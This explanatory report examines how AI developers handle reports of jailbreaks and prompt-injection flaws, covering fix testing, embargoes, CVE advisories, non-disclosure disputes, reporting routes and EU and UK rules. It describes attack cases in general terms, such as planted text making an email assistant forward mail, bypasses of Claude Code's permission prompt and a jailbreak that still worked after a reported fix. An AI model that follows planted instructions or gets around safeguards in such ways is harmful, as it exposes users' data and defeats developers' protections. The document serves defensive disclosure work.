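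A suitable fix for agents is to narrow their permissions, for example by making an email assistant ask before it writes to a new address. But some users will click "yes" without reading, and the approval step is itself code that can fail. In May 2026 Anthropic told researchers that it was working on a broad fix for bypasses of the prompt in which Claude Code asks permission to run a command. It still welcomed reports of new bypasses but expected to close many as duplicates. One broad fix is better than many small ones, provided the company patches the worst cases in the meantime.

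A filter or classifier is quick to add because the model itself doesn't have to change. OpenAI has responded to some weaknesses by changing the software around ChatGPT within days, according to *ACL 2025 Tutorial LLM Guardrails Security LLMSec* (2025), a conference tutorial. Anthropic took about two weeks to build a classifier for Fable 5 in June 2026.

Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because a fix "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both may be right, because a developer can often block a reported technique quickly but needs much longer to train a model that doesn't need the block.

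Retraining isn't always worthwhile. In an example from Cattell and colleagues, a spam filter misses one email, and the developer needs to do little more than add to the training data. An easy, repeatable way around the filter is more serious and may require a different design. Sometimes the developer has to redefine the model's purpose, for example by no longer offering it for medical advice. Retraining also doesn't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

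Before withdrawing a model, a developer can restrict it to users with verified identities. CNAS places this step between fixing the safeguards and cutting off public access. The developer has to build the identity checks before it needs them, as Anthropic learned when it had to suspend Fable 5 for everyone. CNAS also suggests that if a jailbreak lets more people attack a certain kind of system, the government could help the owners of those systems secure them. This is one of the few measures that still works after a model's weights are public.

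### Testing a fix for an attack that sometimes fails

Suppose an attack on an agent worked in 8 of 20 attempts before the repair, and staff now try it 20 more times without success. The repair has almost certainly helped, though the attack may still work occasionally. If the attack still worked 40% of the time, 20 failures in a row would happen by chance about once in 27,000 such tests.

If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that reasonably fits the result:

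*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

| Attempts, all of which fail | Highest success rate that still fits |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A company needs about 300 attempts with no successes before it can announce that it blocks an attack at least 99% of the time. If one attempt succeeds, the company needs about 475 attempts in total.

A fix that blocks 99% of attempts may not stop a patient attacker. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The company should also watch for accounts that keep triggering the filter. Staff should read the answers that get through as well as count them. Anthropic said that when its new Fable 5 classifier missed the reported technique, the model's answer might not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

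Testing a fix with only the original prompt can make it look better than it is, because the new filter may recognise only that prompt. Staff should write several dozen variations and keep some away from the people training the filter. They should also run ordinary requests through it. If the share of harmless requests it blocks rises from 0.5% to 0.8%, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day will refuse 3,000 more each day.

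Running the same test on the old version helps catch a broken script that makes every attack fail. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison because, as Cattell and colleagues point out, users of a hosted model often can't see which version they have and can't reproduce the problem after the fix.

The company should keep the prompts and run them again before every new release. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item that relays an account in *IEEE Spectrum*, says a researcher reported two jailbreaks that worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked them as resolved. A few days before the company's stock market flotation in November 2026, he tried one of them, called Inception, and exactly the same prompts still worked. He says Anthropic didn't answer his reports. This is one man's account, and it doesn't establish whether the first fix failed or was lost in a later model. Rerunning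 the saved prompts would have revealed the problem in either case.

### How long to wait before publishing

The length of an embargo depends heavily on who sets the terms:

| Who sets the terms | How long the details stay private |
|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Typically 45 days if the vendor won't fix the flaw or can't be found |
| Transluce, for security flaws it finds in AI systems | Generally 60 days at most |
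| Anthropic, for flaws it reports to others from 2027 | 30 days if high or critical, 45 if not, 7 if attackers are using the flaw |
| OpenAI, for flaws reported to it | Until it has a fix or sufficient mitigation, then by agreement |
| Anthropic, for flaws reported to its public bounty | Until it confirms in writing |
| Anthropic, for jailbreaks in its biology bounty | Until it gives permission, even after a fix |

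Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026) replaced a 90-day limit with the 30-day and 45-day limits. The old limit was based on the assumptions that people write fixes at human speed and that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw soon. Anthropic no longer believes either, because models can help write fixes and a flaw that one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another.

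Anthropic might, for example, report a high-severity flaw on 4 January 2027. If nobody replies by 19 January, Anthropic aims to take the report to a coordinator. It publishes on 3 February, or on 17 February if the people responsible are making progress and Anthropic grants the extra 14 days they ask for. If they release a patch on 20 January, Anthropic can announce the flaw then but would generally hold back the full technical details until 19 February so that users have time to install the patch.

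Some flaws take longer to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure or in a technical standard that many products share. For these, Anthropic will agree a timetable with the vendor. It has also had trouble keeping to its own deadlines. When it announced the change, it still hadn't published some high-severity and critical flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days.

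Anthropic is stricter with other companies than with itself. When it reports a flaw to a software maker, it gives the maker a fixed number of days before publication, whether or not the repair is finished. A researcher who reports a flaw to Anthropic has to wait for written confirmation before publishing, and Anthropic's terms set no deadline for giving it. There may be good reasons for a longer limit on flaws in AI products, but they don't explain why there is no limit.

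### Advisories and CVE identifiers

OpenAI can issue its own CVE identifiers for flaws in its products. It often reserves an identifier after confirming a flaw and starting the repair, and shares it with the researcher while the public entry is still empty. When the flaw becomes public, OpenAI links the entry to an advisory. It will credit the researcher by name, alias or employer if she asks.

OpenAI's policy does not provide CVE entries for model safety problems, most flaws on its own servers, wrong settings or extra protective measures. Leaving out server flaws makes some sense, because customers mainly use CVE entries to find out what to install, and they have nothing to install when OpenAI repairs its own servers. But they may still want to know that their data was at risk.

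Microsoft made the opposite choice with EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that could have leaked a user's data. The security company Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published it in June as CVE-2025-32711. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on them. Under OpenAI's policy, the same flaw in ChatGPT would probably not have received a CVE number.

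Machine learning flaws have received CVE identifiers inconsistently since people began reporting them. The Proofpoint flaw was the first in a model to get one, according to Cattell and colleagues. CERT/CC published a note about a way to get malware past the security company Cylance's detection model, but that flaw got no CVE. Companies should publish an advisory whether or not a flaw qualifies for an identifier, because waiting for the rules to settle could leave customers uninformed for years.

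An advisory for an AI flaw needs a few things that an ordinary one can omit, including how often the attack worked before and after the fix. The maker of an invented email assistant might write:

> On 3 March a researcher showed us that hidden text could make our assistant forward messages to a stranger. The attack worked in 14 of 40 tests. Since 5 March the assistant has asked for your approval before writing to a new address. On 20 March we added a filter, and the attack then failed in all 300 tests. A different wording might still get past the filter. We searched our logs back to January and found no sign that anyone else had used the attack. You don't need to install anything, but if you have turned approvals off, we recommend turning them back on.

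A customer can act on this, and an attacker learns very little from it.

### The dispute over non-disclosure agreements

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed could cause serious harm, but they object that the non-disclosure agreements in Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology bounties never expire. The agreements also don't clearly allow a researcher to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness, and they may stop her from telling a government. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

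People who report flaws outside the bounties may get no substantive reply. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He got only an automatic reply. He and Gleave suggest that companies may fear creating a record that could help someone sue them for negligence. That is possible, but the email is already a record, and a jury might think worse of a company that ignored it. Understaffing would explain the silence equally well.

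The case for secrecy is serious. Someone who learns how to make a pathogen can't unlearn it, and a developer may need months to deal with the underlying weakness. Even after a fix, a description of the jailbreak shows attackers where to look for variations, and other developers' models may still be vulnerable to it. The dispute over Inception strengthens this case, because a jailbreak declared resolved may still work, which can make publishing it dangerous. But the dispute also weakens the case, because a permanent ban on publication would have prevented outsiders from pointing out publicly that the fix had failed.

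Leaving out the exact prompts doesn't always make publication safe. In February 2026 AISI developed an automated method for refining jailbreaks against models whose inner workings are hidden. CNAS describes it as the start of "a new era of easier jailbreak discovery". A general method like this could be more useful to an attacker than any single prompt, so a rule that lets researchers publish methods but not prompts would sometimes allow the more dangerous disclosure.

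Keeping a jailbreak secret is less useful when other people could easily find it. FAR.AI's researchers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Stopping someone from publishing one of these protects almost nobody. But if a jailbreak took specialists months to find, a long embargo could keep it from attackers for some time. Anthropic justified shorter disclosure deadlines for flaws in other people's software by how likely others were to find them, and it could apply the same test to jailbreaks of its own models.

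Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement. It would cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but a researcher could describe her work in general terms after the fix or after a set period. She could also tell governments and any other developer whose model has the flaw. This seems better than the present terms, but it would need an exception for methods that are dangerous in themselves. Someone outside the company should decide when the exception applies and set a date to review it.

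Anthropic's general policy is less restrictive than its biology bounty. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks "only to coordinate on the timing", and it promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws in other companies' services. But a researcher still can't tell any third party about a flaw in Anthropic's own systems until the company gives her written notice. Read literally, third parties include coordinators such as CERT/CC. Under its public bounty, Anthropic may share her report with third parties as needed to fix the problem.

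The general policy also excludes jailbreaks, so its generous wording applies mainly to ordinary security flaws, where there is less to dispute. The open channel for Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks has similar terms, so Anthropic can extend them to at least some jailbreaks.

The dispute has changed little since August 2026. Anthropic's shorter deadlines apply to the flaws it finds in other people's software and don't change the biology bounty's agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's November proposal for rating the severity of jailbreaks could make it easier to agree which ones need a long embargo, but a rating wouldn't authorize anyone to disclose a jailbreak.

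### Who to tell first

One flaw can affect many companies. A jailbreak may work on models from several developers, and a weakness in one model may appear in every product built on it. The makers of those products rent the model and can't retrain it, but they can restrict what it does, add a filter, switch to another model or turn off the affected feature.

Suppose a researcher plants text on her own web page, and an email assistant that reads the page forwards a test message to an unfamiliar address that she also controls. The assistant's maker rents its model from a developer that also supplies a coding agent and a shop's chatbot. The coding agent can run commands on a customer's computer, while the chatbot can only look up the customer's own order.

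| Day | Who tells whom | What the recipient does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher sends the full report to the email assistant's maker and the model developer | The maker requires approval before the assistant writes to a new address |
| 1 | The developer warns the coding agent's maker | The maker stops the agent from running commands without approval |
| 3 | The developer warns the shop chatbot's maker | The maker confirms that the chatbot can't send or change anything |
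| 5 | The developer tests the attack on rival models and warns any developer affected | Each rival starts its own repair |
| 14 | The developer tells all three makers that its new filter is running | Each maker repeats the test in its own product |
| 30 | The developer, the affected makers and the researcher publish together | Customers check their settings |

The researcher reports the flaw to the email assistant's maker and the model's developer on the first day, because the maker can limit the damage within hours but only the developer can change the model. She should tell each company that the other has the report, so that neither assumes it has to pass the report on or keep it from the other.

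She probably doesn't know who else rents the model, but the developer does. It should warn the coding agent's maker before the chatbot's because a hijacked coding agent could do far more harm. For the first few days, each warning only needs to describe the risk and the settings to change. Leaving out the attack text makes a leak less likely because fewer copies exist.

The makers need to run their own tests on day 14, because one of them may be using an older version of the model or reaching it through a cloud supplier that hasn't added the filter. If the email assistant's maker finds that someone has stolen messages, it should tell the affected users immediately instead of waiting for day 30. Privacy law may also set a deadline for telling them.

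If the researcher had instead found a jailbreak for weapons instructions, the rival developers would hear about it sooner, on the first or second day, because their models might be giving out the same instructions. The shop and the email company could do little about it beyond adding a filter.

### Routes for warning several companies

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) says that researchers often tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. There are now several ways to tell the other developers, though two of those below are only proposals.

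| Route | Does it exist? | Documented use |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reports to each company | Yes | Common, with uneven replies |
| CERT/CC | Yes | A public note on two jailbreaks in April 2025 |
| FLARE-AI | Yes, since July 2026 | Trials in which researchers reported real flaws they had found earlier |
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes, for member companies | An agreement to share information, with no public account of how much they share |
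| Independent clearing house | Proposed | None |
| US government intake through CAISI and the NSA | Proposed | None |

By default, a researcher who finds a flaw that affects several AI services reports it to each company separately, and Anthropic asks researchers to do this. The researcher has to find each company's reporting channel and fill in a different form. Longpre and colleagues, who built FLARE-AI, write that AI researchers with such flaws repeatedly asked them where to report, and that the answer was often several places at once. Eight of the 12 reporting systems they compared coordinate to some extent with other organisations, but recipients don't share reports by default.

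CERT/CC has the best-documented record with jailbreaks. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques that got past the safeguards of several companies' services. Cullen, who wrote the note, reports that various affected vendors supplied statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, and he credits both discoverers by name. One technique, called Inception, is apparently the same one that the researcher in iGuRu.gr's account found working on Claude 19 months later. If so, CERT/CC persuaded companies to act but couldn't make sure that every fix lasted. AI researchers are also still much less familiar with CERT/CC than security specialists are.

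FLARE-AI reduces the paperwork by letting a researcher fill in one form and choose which developers, coordinators and incident databases should get the report. She can also download the report and send it herself, in which case FLARE-AI doesn't store it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a direct connection to CERT/CC's coordination process, but caution that the project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to engage with it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop the tool, which is a good sign but doesn't oblige them to answer reports sent through it.

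The Frontier Model Forum can spread a warning quickly among the largest developers. But an outside researcher has to rely on the company she told first to pass on her finding, and the makers of small applications don't belong to the Forum. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish figures on how often members use the agreement, which it could do without revealing any jailbreaks.

Their larger proposal is an independent clearing house, similar to the Disclosure Coordination Center that Longpre and Appel proposed in 2025. It would accept reports all year, verify each submitter's identity and grade each jailbreak by a common standard. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. Afterwards it would credit the researcher, pay them from a fund that developers contribute to, and publish how long each model's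 fixes took.

The clearing house would solve the researcher's main problem, because she would have to report only once. But it would hold working jailbreaks for every leading model, which would make it an obvious target for thieves. It would also depend on money from the companies it graded. Checking everyone's identity would exclude people who will report only anonymously, so the clearing house should accept anonymous tips even if it can't pay for them or share sensitive material with the sender.

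CNAS's plan gives much of this work to the US government. CAISI and the NSA would receive reports, reproduce and rate jailbreaks, share the results with other agencies and authorise publication. Government testers could judge the danger of a weapons jailbreak better than most companies. But a researcher outside the United States might not want to report one to an American intelligence agency, and the NSA could have its own uses for a technique that gets past a foreign model's safeguards. If the government adopts the plan, it should set a time limit on its power to delay publication.

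An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed the US Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them and help distribute patches. Anthropic has promised to take part, but outside researchers cannot use the clearinghouse to report a jailbreak that works on several companies' models.

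For now, a researcher who finds a flaw should report it directly to each affected company on the same day and keep every receipt. If the flaw affects two or more companies, or a company hasn't replied after 15 days, she should also report it to CERT/CC, through FLARE-AI if she prefers a single form. Before she signs a bounty's non-disclosure agreement, she should ask in writing whether she may still warn the other companies.

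## Judging whether a programme meets its duties and works

Anyone assessing a programme has to check both whether it meets its duties and whether it works, because a company can comply with every disclosure rule and still leave serious flaws unfixed. A company that no rule covers can also run an excellent programme.

### Who must have a disclosure policy

Most companies can still choose whether to have a disclosure policy. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require one from makers of most software and connected devices sold in the EU, and a directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, already requires one from US federal agencies. Two voluntary codes deal with AI directly. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025)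 is the basis for a standard from ETSI, a European standards body.

| Rule | Who it applies to | What it requires | From when | Does it cover model behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: disclosure | Makers of software and devices sold in the EU | A disclosure policy and a contact address | 11 December 2027 | Probably only if the behaviour breaches security |
| Cyber Resilience Act: exploited flaws | The same makers | A warning to the authorities within 24 hours | 11 September 2026 | Probably only if the behaviour breaches security |
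| EU general-purpose AI code | Model developers that sign it | Monitoring after release, with bug bounties as one example | August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for these models began | Yes |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Developers and operators that adopt them | A clear, accessible, published disclosure policy | January 2025 for the code | Mainly security |
| CISA directive | US federal civilian agencies | A published disclosure policy | September 2020 | Mainly security |

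### What the Cyber Resilience Act demands

The Act covers "products with digital elements", such as phone apps. It also covers the service behind an app if the app's maker built it, or had it built, and the app can't work without it. A chatbot available only through a website probably falls outside the Act, although a separate EU directive, NIS2, applies to medium-sized and large providers of cloud services.

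Many AI apps rent their model from another company. The Act excludes cloud services designed and developed independently of the manufacturer, so an app's manufacturer may need a disclosure policy for the app but not for the model. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to whoever maintains that component, but it is less clear whether a rented model counts as a component.

Manufacturers will have to publish and enforce their disclosure policy, and tell buyers where to find it. Users must be able to choose how they get in touch, and automated tools can't be the only option, so an AI company can't make its chatbot the sole way to report a flaw. After releasing a fix, the manufacturer must publish a description of the flaw, its severity and its effects. It may delay this until users have had a chance to install the fix if publishing sooner would do more harm than good.

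These duties start on 11 December 2027, although HackerOne's list of disclosure laws gives 10 December. Products already on the market by then have to comply only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards. Replacing an app's model might count as a substantial modification, and many AI apps would then lose this exemption within months. More than a third of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues surveyed had no reporting channel, and those selling apps in the EU have about a year to create one.

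Manufacturers must already report exploited flaws, including those in older products. In mid-September, Markovic (2026) confirmed in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the reporting website was running. Reports go to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which operates the site, and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT).

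Suppose the maker of an email assistant learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 12 October 2026 that criminals are stealing messages by planting text that the assistant's phone app reads. The company must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. By 9 a.m. on Thursday, it must describe the flaw, the attack and any steps users can take. If a fix is ready on 20 October, the final report is due by 3 November. The company must also inform the affected users.

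A researcher's report of a flaw that no attacker has used doesn't trigger this duty. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that a customer complaint or media report can start the 24-hour deadline, and that the duty continues after a company stops supporting a product. If a researcher writes that criminals are already using a flaw, the email has to reach someone who can act on it the same day.

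The Act also lets anyone report a vulnerability to a national CSIRT or to ENISA, which must keep the information confidential. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the CSIRT must tell the manufacturer without undue delay. Researchers can use this route when a company doesn't answer, although a CSIRT may deal with mandatory reports first.

The Act's security requirements cover unauthorised access and the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and functions, but don't mention harmful answers. Planted text that makes an assistant forward private email therefore fits these requirements well, while a jailbreak that gets instructions for a weapon probably doesn't.

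Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. The organisations that support open-source projects, which the Act calls stewards, don't face fines. They still have to report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026).

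The place to send these reports may change. The law firm Taylor Wessing says the EU's proposed Digital Omnibus would create a single entry point for reports under several laws, including this one and the EU's privacy law. A company setting up its reporting process should check whether the proposal has passed.

### The voluntary codes and the US directive

The EU's general-purpose AI code deals most directly with what models do, but it sets few expectations for disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's assessment of nine AI companies, reports that the code mentions bug bounties as one example of how to monitor a model after release. A developer could choose another method and still comply. Under the code, developers should also give independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. This helps evaluators the developer has chosen, but not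 an outsider who later finds a jailbreak.

The UK code is clearer because provision 6.4 requires developers and system operators to publish a "clear and accessible" disclosure policy and put it into practice. The requirement applies only to organisations that choose to follow the code. Operators include businesses that deploy someone else's model, so a shop that rents a chatbot should have a policy too. The code doesn't apply to academics who build systems purely for research.

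The code also requires developers who can't resolve a security threat to tell the operators, who must tell their users. This provision suits flaws that a developer can only partly fix. The code lists prompt injection and data poisoning among the risks of AI, and requires systems to withstand "adversarial AI attacks". That could include jailbreaks, but the code doesn't specify whether a disclosure policy has to accept reports of harmful answers.

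ETSI published its version of the British government's code as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and later as a European Standard, EN 304 223. The government has said it will update its code to match ETSI's text. An organisation that claims to follow either should say which version it means.

CISA's Binding Operational Directive 20-01 applies to federal agencies, not to the companies that supply them. An agency that puts a chatbot on its website needs a disclosure policy for the site, but the directive doesn't require the model's developer to have one. HackerOne's list also includes a British law on connectable consumer products, which applies to manufacturers, importers and distributors. A smart speaker with an AI assistant would be one such product.

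California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a developer could do this without giving outsiders any way to report a jailbreak. From 2028, Illinois' SB 315 will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have met their obligations under their published safety frameworks, so the audit may not cover disclosure unless the framework does.

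### Six measures and how they mislead

No law listed above requires a company to publish how well its disclosure programme works. Most programmes could calculate the following from their own records:

| Measure | What a good result suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledge | Someone reads the inbox | An automatic reply takes a second |
| Time to decide | Staff can tell real flaws from false ones | Rejecting everything is the fastest decision |
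| Share of reports that are valid | Researchers understand the scope | It also rises when a company scares off beginners |
| Share of valid flaws fixed within 90 days | Reports lead to repairs | A trivial flaw counts as much as a critical one |
| Repeat reporters | Researchers feel well treated | A few loyal regulars can hide the newcomers who gave up |
| Findings published | Researchers are free to speak | More publications may simply mean more flaws |

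Under rain forest puppy's 2000 disclosure policy, an automatic reply didn't count as an answer, and a company can apply the same rule when it measures its own response times. It should also calculate decision times separately for valid and invalid reports, because carefully checking a real flaw takes longer than deleting spam.

The share of reports that are valid depends heavily on how a company defines "valid". If 100 reports include 10 new flaws and 15 accurate duplicates, the company could report a share of 10% or 25%, depending on whether it counts the duplicates. The share can also fall through no fault of the programme, as it did at cURL when the project received many bad AI-written reports.

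Fix rates need a definition of "fixed", especially for models. A company could count a jailbreak as fixed once it fails in 300 consecutive attempts, and separately list flaws that it has only made less likely. Without a shared definition, two companies with identical results could report very different rates.

The number of requests to publish matters as much as the number of papers published. Ten published findings suggest an open company if researchers made 12 requests, but a closed one if they made 60.

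Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that companies publish how often they overrule an independent expert on disputed severity ratings. The expert would hear researchers' appeals, and the company's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert. The published figure would expose a company that routinely marked down other people's findings, but it would mean little for a company with only two or three appeals a year.

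### A quarter that looks better than it is

A hypothetical company receives 400 reports between January and March. It closes 320 of them within three days. Staff find that 40 reports are valid, and engineers fix 22 of those within 90 days.

valid share = 40 ÷ 400 = 10%

fix rate = 22 ÷ 40 = 55%

The median closing time for the 400 reports is the midpoint between the 200th and 201st fastest times. Both belong to the 320 reports closed within three days, so the median is three days or less. It would stay the same even if the company never closed the other 80 reports. Those 80 probably include most of the real flaws, since confirming a flaw takes longer than rejecting a bad report.

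The median time to fix a flaw also looks respectable. For 40 valid flaws, the median lies between the 20th and 21st fastest repair times, both of which were within 90 days. The company could truthfully advertise a median of under three days to close a report and under 90 days to fix a flaw, even though it missed the 90-day target for 18 confirmed flaws.

An average repair time can be even more misleading if it leaves out flaws that are still open. Suppose the 22 repairs took 30 days on average and the other 18 flaws have been open for 200 days. The average is 30 days if the company counts only completed repairs, but about 107 days and rising if it includes the open flaws at their current age.

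Whether 55% is a bad result depends on which flaws are still open. If all 18 are minor, the engineers may have set their priorities well. If they include all four of the quarter's critical flaws, the fix rate makes the programme look much better than it is. The company should therefore publish the rate for each level of severity.

The quick rejections need checking too. Suppose a second reviewer rereads 50 of the 320 quickly closed reports, chosen at random, and finds that staff wrongly rejected two real flaws. At that rate, all 320 would contain about 13 such flaws. Adding them to the 40 known flaws would cut the fix rate to 22 out of 53, or 42%. That figure is a rough estimate, because with a sample of only 50, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 4 missed flaws to 43.

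A flaw reported on 31 March can be fixed as late as 29 June and still meet the 90-day target, so a fix rate that includes it would be premature in April. The 90 days should run from the day the report arrived, because counting from the day staff confirmed the flaw leaves out any delay in triage and makes fixes look faster than they were.

### What outsiders have found

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for its index up to 3 June 2026. A panel of seven experts graded each company in six areas, including risk assessment, which covers bug bounties.

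| Company | Risk assessment grade | What the index found on bounties |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Private bounties, with no stated response times |
| OpenAI | C+ | A two-month biology bounty, with no stated response times |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | An open bounty for AI flaws and a promise to "respond promptly" |
| Meta | D+ | A bounty for privacy and security flaws in Meta AI |
| xAI | D- | A security bounty, with triage in about a day and resolution in about three weeks |
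| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai | F | No public bounty |

The grades are weak evidence about disclosure. Bounties are only one of six indicators in this area, which also include tests for dangerous capabilities, and each expert could decide how much weight to give each indicator. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the grades in a passage about disclosure programmes, where a reader could easily mistake them for grades of those programmes. A company with an F may still have an unpaid channel, because the bounty indicator is about structured programmes that reward or recognise researchers.

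The bounty entries also contain mistakes. The index describes Anthropic's security bounty as private, though Anthropic had opened it to the public almost four weeks before the cut-off date. It leaves out OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which had been public since March. Its summary praises Meta for bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors", but the detailed entry restricts the Meta AI programme to privacy and security issues. These mistakes are understandable in a survey of nine companies and 37 indicators, but anyone relying on an entry should check the company's own page.

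Only xAI's entry in the index gives specific response times. These look good but apply to its security bounty, which excludes model behaviour. Under the bounty's rules, researchers must send model issues to a separate safety email address.

Barton-Cooper sent his October 2025 jailbreak report to that address and got only the automatic reply. If that reply counts as an acknowledgement, xAI acknowledged his report almost instantly. The security bounty's averages wouldn't include the report, so xAI's published times could be accurate without showing researchers how it handles jailbreaks.

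This is a single case, described by the person who sent the report. The company, now called SpaceXAI, may have fixed the flaw without telling him, and the case doesn't show how it treats other safety reports. But he had followed the company's instructions, and a working programme should have sent him a reply from a person about a chemical weapon report, however many other reports were waiting.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried the reporting tools inside Google's products. The thumbs-down button let them mark an answer as unsafe but did not confirm that anyone had received the complaint. A separate form for legal problems carried a warning that submitting it did not guarantee any action. Neither had a place to explain how a jailbreak worked. These tools may still help Google improve ordinary answers, but researchers cannot measure how well the tools work.

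Figures for OpenAI's safety bounty are also hard to interpret because part of the period they cover may have been a private trial. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on an effective altruism forum, reports that the programme had rewarded only six vulnerabilities and that the average recent payment was $250, the minimum. The post dates the programme to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it publicly.

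The post gives three possible explanations. OpenAI's systems may already be fairly robust, which the author thinks is most likely. Too few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may be defining valid flaws narrowly to save money. The number of submissions would help show which explanation is right. Six rewards from 20 reports would suggest that few people were looking, while six from 2,000 would raise questions about the scope, the quality of the reports or the way OpenAI judges them.

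### Whether fear of lawsuits keeps companies quiet

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore jailbreak reports for fear of negligence claims. They draw on legal scholars who warned in 2024 that such fears could deter developers from documenting risks. If staff agreed in an internal note that a jailbreak was dangerous, and someone later used it to hurt people, a victim's lawyer could show the note to the court.

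OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, has been cited as evidence that companies worry about liability. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI later retreated from its position. The episode shows that at least one developer wanted less legal exposure, but not that any developer ignored a report for that reason. A different company failed to answer Barton-Cooper.

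Ignoring a warning can also create liability, because negligence cases often depend on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. An automatic reply helps to prove that the warning arrived. If the company investigated and reasonably decided to wait, it can at least explain that decision in court, which it cannot do if it never opened the email.

European law makes it harder for companies to justify staying silent about security flaws. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to document the vulnerabilities they learn of and any relevant information from third parties, so choosing not to keep a record could lead to a fine. Under the Act, notifying the authorities does not by itself increase a company's liability, but a customer can still sue over the flaw.

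These rules probably don't cover a jailbreak whose only result is dangerous advice, so the incentive that worries Barton-Cooper and Gleave could remain in the cases where the harm might be greatest. Until the law is clearer, it is safest for a company to record what it received, what it tested, what it decided and why. Staff should keep these notes factual and leave speculation about legal blame to the lawyers.

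### Checks an outsider can make

A researcher, customer or journalist can learn a good deal from public pages in about an hour:

1. Open the company's security.txt file. See whether it has expired and whether its link leads to the current policy.
2. Look for instructions on reporting a jailbreak. If the security policy excludes jailbreaks, it should link to another channel with its own promises.
3. Write down every time limit the company sets for itself. Many policies promise a quick acknowledgement but give no limit for a decision, a fix or permission to publish.
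4. Read the safe harbour to see whether it authorises testing and protects accounts, or only promises not to sue.
5. Take three recent advisories and work out how long each repair took. For EchoLeak, Microsoft's Copilot flaw, it was about four months.
6. Check any published statistics for missing totals. "We fixed 22 flaws" means little without the number of valid reports and the age of those still open.
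7. Look at who gets credit. A long list of recent names suggests that newcomers get through, but some researchers prefer to stay anonymous.
8. For an app or device sold in the EU from December 2027, find the contact point and disclosure policy in the instructions that come with the product.
9. Search for accounts by researchers who have reported flaws, including people whose reports the company rejected.

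The last check, reading researchers' public accounts of how the company handled their reports, takes the most judgement. Researchers who feel cheated are more likely to write about it than those who got a polite reply and a fix, and some complaints come from people whose reports were wrong. An account is more convincing if it includes dates, the company's replies and enough evidence for someone else to assess the flaw. Outsiders can't read the reports the company rejected, so the best substitute is several such accounts from people who don't know each other.
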